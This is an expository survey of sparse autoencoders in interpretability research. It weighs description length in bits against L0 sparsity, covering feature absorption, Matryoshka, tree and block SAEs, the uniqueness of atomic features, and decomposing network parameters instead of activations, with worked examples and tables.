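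Counting bits wouldn't prevent absorption in ordinary SAEs. Full absorption turns "animal" and "bird" into the "generic animal" and "bird" features in the table above, which reduces the total from 0.610 bits to 0.544 when each feature is coded separately. Absorption saves bits for any parent present on less than half of all inputs, because removing the children makes the parent rarer, so it takes fewer bits to send. It is the extreme case of splitting, in which the child never occurs without the parent. Only the code that conditions the child on the parent uses fewer bits, and for rare features the difference is very small.

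Even that small margin depends on the features being yes-or-no. Suppose each active feature also needs a 7-bit strength, and the strengths of "animal" and "bird" rise and fall together. The hierarchy then sends a second strength on the 2% of inputs with birds, which adds 0.14 bits, more than fifty times what it saved. The splitting example reverses in the same way. If red and triangle always had matching strengths when both were present, splitting would send one strength instead of two on 1% of inputs, saving 0.07 bits against the 0.016 it wastes. In both cases, minimising bits and minimising L0 would then select the same features. But if the strengths vary separately, a single direction with a fixed mixture can't follow both. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in their toy model, the parent came back on alongside the child at a strength of only 0.22. Two features are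 active again, so L0 is no lower than for the hierarchy. The penalty on strengths is still lower, because the strengths total 1.49 instead of 2.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over.

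A later paper, *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), uses "absorption" for something nearly opposite, where one shared parent direction replaces the children. Suppose k children are active, each the sum of the parent direction and an individual part of length α, and every active feature adds a penalty λ to the squared error. Coding the children gives a penalty of λk and no error. Coding only the parent gives a penalty of λ and a squared error of α²k. The parent alone has the lower total once λ exceeds α²k / (k − 1), which is 1 for two children with α² = 0.5. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched between the two codes close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Pressure to lower L0 can therefore erase specific features, as well as stop general ones from firing in some cases where they apply. A description length with a fixed error tolerance ε has no λ to set, and it allows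 the parent alone only if α²k is at most ε.

### Setting L0 instead of minimising it

All of this concerns what happens when L0 is pushed down. Some recent work suggests that the damage comes from pushing it too far. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. As the SAEs widened, the best match for the prefix "a" first got worse, as splitting would predict, and then recovered at the largest sizes. But the largest SAEs also had 128 active features per input where the smaller ones had 32 or 64. When the smaller SAEs got the same allowance as the largest, the dip disappeared. (What the paper calls "description length" is the maximum number of active features, not a number of bits.)

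*Sparse but Wrong* reports a sharper version of the same result. In one experiment, the data had five true features, with two active on average. An SAE that started from the correct directions but was limited to 1.8 active features moved away from them during training. The paper also compares wrong and correct directions on data with 11 active features on average, using a limit of 5. The wrong directions had an error of 2.73, and the correct ones had an error of 4.88.

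Description length would avoid this trap only if the error tolerance ε were small. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the error first, so a small ε would disqualify both of those dictionaries, and the search would move on to SAEs with more active features. With ε = 3, the wrong dictionary would qualify, but the correct one with 5 active features would not. The correct dictionary would also qualify with all 11 features active, but its description would probably be longer than the wrong one's.

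### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

If the trouble is that conventional SAEs treat a hierarchy as a flat list, one remedy is to build the hierarchy in. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, which use several nested dictionary sizes, for example 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, so must the first 6,144, and so on. The training loss is the sum of the errors at every size. A general feature among the first 2,048 is therefore penalized if it fails to fire on "short", because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the specific feature that would otherwise compensate.

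In tests on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs of the same sparsity. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. On models trained to play board games, where the true features are known, the Matryoshka design showed no clear advantage.

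Bussmann and colleagues justify Matryoshka SAEs entirely by the problems that sparsity causes. They give no description-length argument and don't cite the one by Ayonrinde and colleagues. It is also unclear whether their design would shorten the description. By the simple bound, with 7-bit strengths, the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs both take 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits per token, but the BatchTopK SAE reconstructs better. To match its error, the Matryoshka SAE would need a few more active features, and so more bits. The finer entropy count might reverse this ranking, since the early features in a Matryoshka SAE fire more often than the later ones and uneven frequencies shorten the code. A code that conditioned later features on earlier ones might shorten it further. Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure the code length in either of these ways.

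Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, come much closer to the structure that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed. Each feature in their SAE can have a parent, and its activation is set to zero unless the parent is active. They cite Ayonrinde and colleagues' criticism that standard SAEs neglect hierarchy, but they train on the reconstruction error at each level of the tree and do not count bits.

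Their main finding is that a child firing only when its parent does is not enough to establish a meaningful hierarchy, so choosing the tree by bits can mislead. In one of their SAEs, a feature with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and many specific features fired only when it did. In another, a feature for words like "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it was active whenever the feature for those words was. A conditional code would still save bits on such pairs. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens takes 0.0114 bits per token with its own code and 0.0091 when sent only if the 20% feature is active. A more specific parent, active on 1% of tokens, would reduce this to 0.0047. So the shortest code favours more specific parents, but the saving depends only on how often the features fire together. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the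 parent's direction, as well as the child's, to point towards the child's concept. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also builds the hierarchy into the SAE, to improve interpretability and reduce computation.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares SAEs by bit count, citing Ayonrinde and colleagues for the idea. Its SAEs group directions into small blocks that switch on together, a structure that Ayonrinde and colleagues had mentioned as a promising special case of their trees. Naming four features out of 25,000 takes 58 bits, whereas naming one block of four out of 6,250 takes under 13, even though L0 is 4 in both cases. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, the block design took fewer bits than an ordinary SAE to reach a fixed level of distortion, at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. The description was shortest with blocks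 of two to four dimensions, and the best size shrank somewhat as the dictionary widened.

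## Does the bit count pick out a unique and better set of features?

Researchers at Anthropic were scoring dictionaries in bits more than a year before Ayonrinde and colleagues made their proposal. In May 2023 they posted a short note, *Features as the Simplest Factorization*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site. The note addresses the problem of choosing a dictionary size, which researchers must do before training an SAE. Without a list of true features, nobody can tell whether a dictionary has missed some of them or has started to break single features into pieces.

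The note defines features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. It writes the activation matrix A as SD, where S holds the strengths and D is the dictionary. It then fits a probability distribution to the entries of S and D and computes the entropy, called the "total information". A larger dictionary usually adds bits to D, while a sparser code removes bits from S, so the total may have a minimum somewhere in between. In synthetic data with a known number of features, the total fell until the dictionary reached that size and rose after it.

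A small invented example shows how a bounce can arise. Suppose 100-dimensional activations contain 200 true features, exactly four of them are active on each of 100,000 inputs, and every number takes 8 bits. A dictionary of 100 independent directions can rebuild any activation, but it nearly always needs all 100 of them, while the true dictionary needs four. A dictionary of 400 that arbitrarily splits each true feature in two also needs four, but identifying each one takes more bits because there are more to choose from.

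| Directions in the dictionary | Active per input | Names and strengths (bits per input) | Dictionary (bits per input) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.8 | 800.8 |
| 200 | 4 | 57.9 | 1.6 | 59.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 62.0 | 3.2 | 65.2 |

The minimum is steep on one side and shallow on the other. It also depends on the splits being arbitrary. If the features overlapped as often as the red triangles in the earlier example, a split dictionary could have the shorter description, and the minimum would be at a dictionary larger than the true size. A minimum at the true size in synthetic data therefore shows that the count can work when the features are close to independent, but not that it works for language models.

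### Two explanations of one activation

Even with the dictionary fixed, an activation can have more than one description. Let f₁ and f₂ be directions at right angles, each of length 1, and suppose the dictionary also contains f₃, which has length 1 and points along f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + 3.16f₃.

Either f₁ and f₂ or f₁ and f₃ can reproduce the activation exactly. Both decompositions use two features, so L0 and reconstruction error are the same for both. The choice matters because a reader would explain the activation by the labels of the features used.

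In practice the encoder determines which one is used, but it isn't part of the message, and a different encoder trained for the same decoder might give the other. One could choose the side with the smaller sum of strengths, which is 2 on the left and 7.16 on the right, but that adds a third criterion to error and L0 without a clear reason to use that sum rather than some other measure of size.

Description length replaces L0 instead of adding to it, and it usually breaks the tie, because rare strengths take more bits than common ones. Suppose f₁ appears alone, at strength 1, in half of the cases where it appears, and with f₂ in the other half. Under the left-hand description, its strength is always 1 and takes no bits beyond those recording that the feature is on. Under the right-hand description, its strength is 1 half the time and 4 half the time, which takes one more bit whenever f₁ is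 active, so the left-hand description is shorter. If f₁ never appeared without f₂, though, its strength would always be 1 under one description and always 4 under the other, and the two would take the same number of bits.

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, contains a real example. In a 16K-feature SAE for layer 16, features 2861, 12998 and 16146 (f₁, f₂ and f₃) approximately satisfy f₃ = f₂ − 0.01f₁. The automatic labels for the first two mention only symbols, while the description that uses the third also includes expressions of inability. A quick search on a laptop found this example, so there are probably others.

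The example is less clean than it looks. If the relation held exactly, f₂ and f₃ would be less than 0.6 degrees apart. They would be practically the same direction with two different labels, which makes the labels at least as suspect as the strengths. A bit count could still select one of the two features, by how often each is active and how strongly, but it wouldn't determine which label is right. If the relation holds only loosely, swapping one feature for the other changes the reconstruction.

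### When a sparse dictionary is the only one

Choosing the dictionary is a larger part of the problem than choosing strengths for a given one, because the dictionary itself varies. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features. They nevertheless prove that, under certain assumptions, only one efficient dictionary exists.

They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, with non-negative strengths. They call these features atomic and call K the "description length", though it isn't measured in bits. In their first theorem, they prove that no other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can have a smaller K, whatever its size. One with fewer than M entries must have a K at least twice as large. One with the same size and the same K is the original dictionary in a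 different order.

They explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning could invent one word for the pair and drop the separate words. Describing a tree on its own would then take two words, the new one and another that means "no sidewalk". The proof makes this precise by showing that if the rival uses fewer than 2K directions per input, each atomic direction can be paired with a different direction in the rival, so the rival has at least M directions.

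The theorem needs two conditions, and both affect the earlier examples. One is that no combination of up to 2K directions in a dictionary comes close to cancelling out unless its coefficients are all small. The choosing problem breaks this condition, since −3f₁ + f₂ − 3.16f₃ is exactly zero. So does a dictionary that keeps "tree" and "sidewalk" and adds a direction for the two together. The theorem's definition of a dictionary excludes redundant ones like these, so the theorem doesn't settle whether they are better.

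The other condition, richness, requires every set of K features to occur, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the resulting data points. Yes-or-no features fail this because their strengths never vary, which is why splitting "red" and "triangle" could lower L0 in the worked case. Any finite dataset also fails when K is at least 2, because each data point lies on its own line through the origin. Without richness, a lookup table can therefore describe the data with one active feature per input.

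The theorem's conclusion mostly holds when description length is measured in bits. With 131,072 features, K = 64 and 7-bit strengths, the simple bound gives 64 × (7 + 17) = 1,536 bits for the most complicated input. A dictionary half as large would need K = 128, which gives 2,944 bits. However, a code's average length depends on how often each input occurs, and the theorem shows only that some input needs twice as many features. If that input is rare, a dictionary with a single feature for a common combination of features could still have the shorter average description.

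Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and don't reconstruct exactly, so Peng and colleagues prove a further result, the recovery principle. It applies to dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible at their size, if they use the correct K and each feature in any pair sometimes appears without the other. Such a dictionary approximately recovers every feature more frequent than a constant times the combined frequency of all the features it has no room for. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary size. That square root is only 362 for a dictionary of 131,072 features, though their simulations recovered far more features than the theory guarantees.

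They proved a version for hierarchies as well, with two children for each parent. In this case, the theory fixes when each feature is active but not its direction. For a parent a and child c with strengths z_a and z_c,

z_a·a + z_c·c = (z_a + λz_c)·a + z_c·(c − λa)

for any λ of zero or more. Both sides activate the same features on the same inputs. A bit count could separate them, because the parent's strengths have a different distribution for each λ, but Peng and colleagues don't count bits.

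They tested the recovery results on their two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts. If small SAEs find true features, larger SAEs should contain them too. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share features, and between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Large SAEs should also recover general and specific features together. On letter prefixes, cities and biological species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features.

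Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, so they could be about 45 degrees apart. Chance matches are very unlikely in 3,072 dimensions, where random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.02. The results are good evidence that something stable exists for SAEs to find. They are weaker evidence that the stable features are atomic, since several SAEs could learn the same non-atomic feature, and they don't test the uniqueness theorem directly.

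### Blocks instead of single directions

The theory of atomic features assumes that each feature is one direction. If two directions are always active together, richness fails, and any rotation of the pair within its plane describes the data equally well. *Structuring Sparsity* starts from evidence that vision models have directions that are active together in this way. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, and SAE features divide the orientations in a similar way. One block of 16 directions trained on the same layer stayed active for all orientations. As a test curve turned through a full circle, the block's contribution to the activation traced a closed loop.

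For each input, these block-sparse featurizers keep the k blocks with the largest overall strength and use all b directions within them. The experimenters built three kinds. The "vanilla" kind has an unconstrained encoder and decoder. The Grassmannian kind keeps the directions in each block at right angles to each other and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. The group lasso kind replaces the fixed k with a penalty.

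In synthetic data made by adding up circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53%. That is a test of the method under its own assumptions. For real activations there is no such answer key, and reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so the experimenters turned to description length. With G blocks and N activations, their count for an activation x is

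L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The other terms are the bits for the strengths z, the leftover error r and the dictionary D. This is a more complete message than the one Ayonrinde and colleagues counted, since it includes the decoder and makes the sender pay for errors larger than the tolerance.

The experimenters counted the bits for the strengths and the leftover error with a formula based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with descriptions that allow some error. In the original formula, a number with variance σ², sent with an allowed squared error of δ, takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or none if σ² is below δ. The experimenters used the smoother ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ), so a variance 15 times the allowed error takes 2 bits. The smooth version also assigns bits to errors that are already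 within the tolerance. Leftover error with a variance of exactly δ in each of 768 dimensions takes no bits under the original formula and 384 under the smooth one.

They encoded the dictionary with ½ log₂ N bits per free number, much as Ramírez and Sapiro did. With 4,096 blocks of four directions and 100 million activations, the dictionary takes about 1.7 bits per activation. Rotating the directions within a block doesn't change the reconstruction, so they left those rotations out of the count. The code therefore describes the subspace each block spans, and the individual directions within it have no separate meaning.

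To set the tolerance, the experimenters rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could use them. Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped as long as the activations kept at least 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%. They used 80%, a distortion of 0.2, as their main setting. Testing performance is a better way to choose a tolerance than convenience, but the right tolerance depends on the task.

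At that setting, the Grassmannian kind took fewer bits at every width and sparsity, and the fewest with two to four directions per block. The paper attributes the saving largely to the bits needed to identify directions, because identifying a block identifies all its directions at once.

That can't explain the shape of the published curves, though. On each curve, the blocks grow while the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed, so the names take the same number of bits at every point. Larger blocks also add directions and strengths. The description gets shorter only as long as the leftover error shrinks by more bits than the extra strengths add, which stops at about four directions per block.

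The other two kinds make the best block size less certain. The vanilla kind, which is an ordinary SAE at b = 1, gave the shortest description with blocks of one to three directions, so in some settings the ordinary SAE was at least as good. The group lasso kind tolerated the largest blocks but left more error. According to the appendix, the minima are shallow, the grid of sizes is coarse, and only the general direction of the effect is reliable. The figure of two to four has some independent support, since the strengths occupied only about three dimensions on average even when the experimenters allowed 16 directions per block.

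The blocks were also better features by some measures that don't involve bits. For each ImageNet category, the experimenters looked for the one feature that best detected it, and blocks outperformed single directions at every sparsity. The advantage kept growing with block size, however, so this test doesn't favour blocks of three over larger ones. In computer-rendered scenes, they found one block that tracked how much sunlight fell on an object and another that tracked its shadow, whatever the object was. They expect the same design to work poorly for language and video, where features may be organised differently.

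### What happens when L0 is wrong

The recovery principle assumes the correct K, and the block code compares dictionaries at a chosen k. *Sparse but Wrong* examines SAEs trained with the wrong number of active features. When the number is too low, wrong directions can reconstruct the data better than correct ones, and the SAE mixes features according to their correlations. In a toy model with five features, one feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the SAE's directions for those four each absorbed a little of it. When the correlation was reversed, they absorbed a negative amount. By the same logic, a "French poetry" feature in a language model could contain a negative "Harry Potter" component if the two rarely occur together.

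A theorem in the paper shows that if L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training by gradient descent moves away from it. The resulting errors can also persist after L0 is raised to the correct value. In a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while SAEs that began at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many intact, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

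To find the right L0, the paper proposes measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, since directions that share components point in similar ways. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also the value that gave the best results on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks using only a few SAE features at a time. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best L0, since at 750 some features seemed cleaner and others more mixed.

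*Sparse but Wrong* argues that a bit count can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because changing L0 changes the reconstruction, and the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. The objection is right about that 2024 procedure. At a fixed width, the smallest L0 that meets the reconstruction tolerance will usually give the shortest description, so the tolerance effectively determines L0.

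A code that includes the leftover error, like the one for blocks, can compare dictionaries that don't reconstruct equally well. The toy model with 50 features gives a rough test. At an L0 of 5, the dictionary with mixed directions leaves a squared error of 2.73. If this error is spread evenly over the 50 feature directions, active strengths have a variance of about 1, and the correct dictionary with 11 active features leaves no error, the smooth formula gives the following bits per input.

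| Allowed error per direction (δ) | Mixed directions, 5 active | Correct directions, 11 active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 72 |

The correct dictionary has the lower bit count when the allowed error is small, and the mixed one does when it is large. The two counts are equal at an allowed error of about 0.05 per direction, or 2.5 over all 50, which is close to the error the mixed dictionary leaves. Including the leftover error in the bit count therefore makes it possible to compare SAEs with different L0, but the result still depends on the allowed error.

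## Why might compressing activations miss what the network computes?

Every bit count so far has measured the cost of describing activations, usually those of a single layer. Someone who knows which features are present at layer 8 still doesn't know what the layer does with them. A description of the computation itself would include that information. The argument for describing the computation begins with doubt about whether an SAE compresses anything at all.

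### What an SAE can shorten

SAEs are far too long to serve as a description of the network alone. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which already specify everything it does. An SAE with 25,000 features has about 38 million numbers in its encoder and decoder, so one for each of the 12 layers adds up to about 460 million, 3.7 times the network's parameter count. Researchers would still need the parameters, or some other record of how the features at one layer produce those at the next.

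People who see SAEs as compression reply that the description should cover the network together with its data. A network that computes in superposition can perform different calculations on different inputs, and its parameters alone don't show which ones it performs on a given input. A complete record would list, for every input, which activations were combined with which weights, and with what result. That record is much larger than the network, and an SAE can shorten part of it to a list of active features. With the GPT-2 figures, the SAE's code for layer 8 saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token. The decoder takes about 154 million bits, so the total saving exceeds the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens, provided that the 7% of variance the SAE leaves unexplained doesn't matter.

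A record of a network's computation covers the effect of every weight on every token, so its length grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a large model, this makes it much longer than the network and its training text combined. The text alone adds far less. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the text is larger than the network only by a constant factor.

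Minimizing the number of active parts per input can't be the only goal, because a lookup table with one feature for every input would score best on that measure. A useful description also reuses its parts. If a new sentence combines a date, a name and a question, and the dictionary already has a feature for each, the sentence adds three feature labels and three strengths to the message, and the dictionary doesn't grow.

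Another objection is that anyone who wants a shorter description could train a smaller network instead. The reply is that a smaller network with the same abilities would have to fit the same computations into fewer neurons, so the description of what happens on each input would be about as long. That is plausible, but it assumes that the two networks work in the same way, which may not be true.

The harder problem is that "part" and "active" have no agreed meaning here. If any computer program counts as a description, sending GPT-2 once and then only the text gives a shorter description than any SAE. SAEs also do worse if we count the parameters in a fixed set of linear maps. We could instead count the connections in a circuit of additions and multiplications that imitates the network on the data. An SAE might do well on that measure if few of its features connect to one another, but it isn't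 clear that it would do better than even the original network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related proposal, which measures how well someone understands a network by how much that understanding shortens mathematical proofs about its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and colleagues settled the matter for activations by stipulating independent additivity. Someone who accepts that a description should list the active parts for each input still has to decide what is being divided into parts.

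### Structure that comes from the data

The pen strokes in the MNIST experiment could only be structure in the data, because no network had processed the images. An SAE trained on a network's layer also picks up structure from the data. Some regularities in the activations come from the network's computation, while others are carried over unchanged from language. Both kinds shorten the description, so the bit count doesn't distinguish them.

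Braun and colleagues imagine a hidden layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, could describe this layer with ever finer features, because text contains ever finer distinctions. But the layer would do the same multiplication whatever the text is about, so they argue that the shortest description of its parameters would be a single component that does this multiplication.

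Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote both *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and the paper by Ayonrinde and colleagues, gave a similar example in a 2025 interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. His example adds a 90-degree rotation between the compression and the readout in the toy model with five features in two dimensions. An SAE trained on the activations before the rotation finds the five corners of a pentagon, and one trained after it finds the same corners, rotated. On a French text, the "French" feature is active in both SAEs, but neither shows the rotation, which the network needs on every input. Sharkey would want a decomposition of the parameters to find one component for each feature in the compression and the readout, plus one for the rotation. He expected the method to do this but couldn't recall whether his team had got it to work.

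One could try to recover the turn from the features by recording how those before it connect to those after it. That takes five connections for the pentagon and 500 if a larger SAE has split each feature into a hundred, while the turn itself remains a matrix of four numbers. For two SAEs of 25,000 features on either side of a layer in GPT-2 small, there are 625 million possible connections. A matrix that maps 768 dimensions to 768 has about 590,000 entries. Most of the connections might be zero, but Braun and colleagues point out that ordinary SAE training gives no reason to expect that. (Jacobian SAEs add a penalty for exactly this purpose.)

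The argument about the matrix depends on superposition. Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions held only 768 features, all at right angles. Its matrix would then divide exactly into 768 pieces, each of which reads only one feature. For an input with 65 active features, it would take about 1,080 bits to identify the 65 pieces needed and record each one's strength at 7 bits. Keeping the matrix whole would take about 5,400 bits, if the code spends 7 bits on every dimension that a component uses. The shortest description would therefore split the matrix feature by feature, and the components would mirror the structure of the data.

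With 25,000 features in the same 768 dimensions, the matrix can't be split into one component per feature. Each component would have to handle its feature at full strength with the others removed, so together they would add up to far more than the original matrix. The matrix stays a single component because components must sum to the network's parameters. An SAE doesn't have this constraint and can add features as long as they shorten the code. The constraint also rules out a component for every input in a large dataset if, as Braun and colleagues think, a network can't implement more mechanisms than it has parameters.

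### Features that the network only passes along

In GPT-2, as in most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. A feature that layer 3 writes and layer 9 reads is therefore also present in the activations at layers 4 to 8. If there are 25,000 features and each strength takes 7 bits, this feature adds 21.6 bits to the description of the activations at each of those layers, or 108 bits in all, even if none of them uses it. Some features may reach the last layer without affecting the output.

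A description of the network's computation leaves features out of the layers that ignore them. Braun and colleagues say that components obtained by decomposing a network's parameters should ignore directions that have no activations or no downstream effect. An activation SAE can avoid describing directions with no downstream effect only if its error tolerance applies to the network's output instead of the activation vector. Even then, features that pass through a layer unused on their way to a later one stay in the description, because removing them would damage the output.

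A feature's direction may also reflect what the network does with that feature. In one SAE, the feature for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to features for physics, Germany and famous people. The SAE treats these as separate units, so it doesn't explain why their directions are similar. Braun and colleagues argue that the Einstein feature points partly in the physics direction because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies in that direction, but they didn't test this hypothesis. Sharkey conceded to Filan that it might only shift the problem to the mechanisms, which could have an unexplained geometry of their own.

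Braun and colleagues use the same idea to define "feature", a word researchers have used for years without agreeing on its meaning. They suggest that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to the pair. If any function of the input counted, it would be as good a feature as "cat". Their definition also allows features that match no concept people have yet, which a definition requiring interpretability would exclude. Some mechanisms, like the rotation, correspond to no feature because no property of the input switches them on or off. They are better thought of as steps in the network's algorithm.

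### Few features with many mechanisms, and the reverse

How far apart can the two descriptions be? Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features for the activations entering a layer, and a decomposition of that layer's parameters has 1,000 components. With 10 bits for the name and 7 for the value, each active item takes about 17 bits. (For components, this assumes the simplest kind, since the full formula adds bits for larger ones.)

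If a long travel article ends with "The capital of France is", the activation might contain 100 features for things like the article's subject, tone and language. The layer might need only three mechanisms to make "Paris" a more likely next word, and it would pass everything else along. Describing the activation would then take about 1,700 bits, while describing the computation would take about 51.

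If the only active feature is the one for Einstein, the layer might apply 50 mechanisms to it, which deal with physics, German names, the twentieth century and other things the layer stores about him. The activation would then take 17 bits to describe, and the computation would take about 850.

| Layer's situation | Active features | Bits for the activation | Active mechanisms | Bits for the computation |
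|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded activation, little work | 100 | about 1,700 | 3 | about 51 |
| One feature, much work | 1 | about 17 | 50 | about 850 |

Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. A dictionary that minimises bits would score very well in the Einstein case, but we would learn almost nothing from it about what the layer does there. And an SAE needing 100 features for the travel article isn't evidence that the layer is doing anything complicated.

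The Einstein example requires superposition, for the same reason the matrix example did. If every feature had its own dimension, the layer's weights would divide into one piece per feature, and the Einstein piece could hold everything the layer does with that feature. One active feature would then mean one active component in each weight matrix. When features outnumber dimensions, they can't all have their own piece, so Einstein, Curie and Bohr have to share a physics mechanism. Even without superposition, the number of active features can differ from the number of active components across a whole network, because an SAE decomposes the activations of one layer, while a single feature in that layer can trigger computation in every later layer.

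### How far the data still matter

Decomposing parameters instead of activations still depends on the data. Filan gives the example of a car. Whenever the car is running, both the steering wheel and the speedometer are in use, so a method that looks for parts it can remove on some occasions would never find a case where the wheel is needed but the speedometer isn't. It would have no basis for separating them into two mechanisms, and merging them would even shorten the description, because the pair would need one name instead of two.

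Sharkey answered that the result depends on what the car is for and which journeys the test includes. If the only goal is to get from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing. The brakes are easier to separate from the engine, because the car drives just as well without them on a stretch of road that needs no braking. He agreed with Filan that the method needs data from every kind of situation in which one mechanism might operate without another.

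Both parameter decompositions and SAEs depend on the data. In an SAE, the inputs determine which activations there are to describe. In a parameter decomposition, they determine which parts of the network a method can tell apart, but the parts must still add up to the trained weights. Sharkey thinks that studying the parameters will support firmer claims about how a network behaves on new inputs, because the parameters are what generalise. He also said that a good method should give the same decomposition when the training text changes somewhat, and that a sufficiently adversarial set of inputs would make it fail. How sensitive parameter decomposition is to the choice of inputs remains an open question.

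### Whether few mechanisms are active

These arguments support describing the computation, but they don't establish that the description will be short. Even the decomposition with the fewest active components may have many. With 1,000 components, listing the active ones at 17 bits each takes fewer bits than sending all 1,000 values at 7 bits each only if fewer than about 410 are active. A short description therefore depends on the network using only a fraction of its mechanisms on any input. Braun and colleagues write that they "suspect" this is true of many networks.

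There is also a theoretical reason to share this suspicion. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) showed how to pack many small networks, or circuits, into a large network that has too few neurons to give each circuit its own. The packing works only if few circuits run on any one input, because circuits that share neurons and directions interfere with each other. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects some of the original error estimates and finds that the largest error comes through idle circuits. Signals from the active circuits leak into the idle ones, whose weights process them and return the result to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. A network of width D can therefore hold at most about D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d if z of them run at once, leaving aside constants and logarithms. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, that is 10,000 circuits if one runs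 at a time, about 1,100 if three do and 100 if ten do. Since 100 circuits would fit without sharing neurons, superposition gains nothing by this estimate once ten run at once. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the construction with hand-coded weights and found that it worked for T circuits when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. That allows only 40 circuits in the same example. Sharing neurons would fit more circuits than giving each its own only if the network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

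This shows what must be true if a network computes many things in superposition, but not that trained networks do so. Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would reward learning rarely active circuits. There may be other ways to fit many functions into few neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model and notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference.

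The approach also assumes that a network's weights are the sum of the weights for each mechanism. This is at least approximately true of the circuits in Bushnaq and Mendel's construction. It is also true of the toy networks studied by Braun and colleagues, who call it an empirical question whether it holds for larger networks.

Some networks may not have a sparse decomposition at all. A small network trained to add numbers on a clock face (modular addition) receives only two active input features, one for each number. Sharkey told Filan that such a network might use all its mechanisms on every input, in which case the method would return the original network as a single component. He was willing to accept that result, noting that these networks are unusual and trained quite differently from the language models he wants to understand.

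## How is the description length of a network's computation defined?

Braun and colleagues define the description length of a network's computation on an input as the number of bits it takes to list the parameter components the network needs for that input. They derive it first for the simplest possible components, then for components of any size.

### Components that read one direction and write one direction

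The simplest component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, P = UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. For every input, it takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V and outputs U scaled by the result. In the pentagon network, the part of the readout that detects French is a rank-one matrix.

Each component has an attribution on each input, A_c(x), which estimates how much the output would change without the component. Braun and colleagues compute it from gradients. Suppose that raising one weight by 1 would raise the network's output by 0.5, and raising another by 1 would lower it by 0.2. A component that holds 2 of the first weight and 1 of the second then has an attribution of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. (With several outputs, the attribution is the square root of the average squared effect.)

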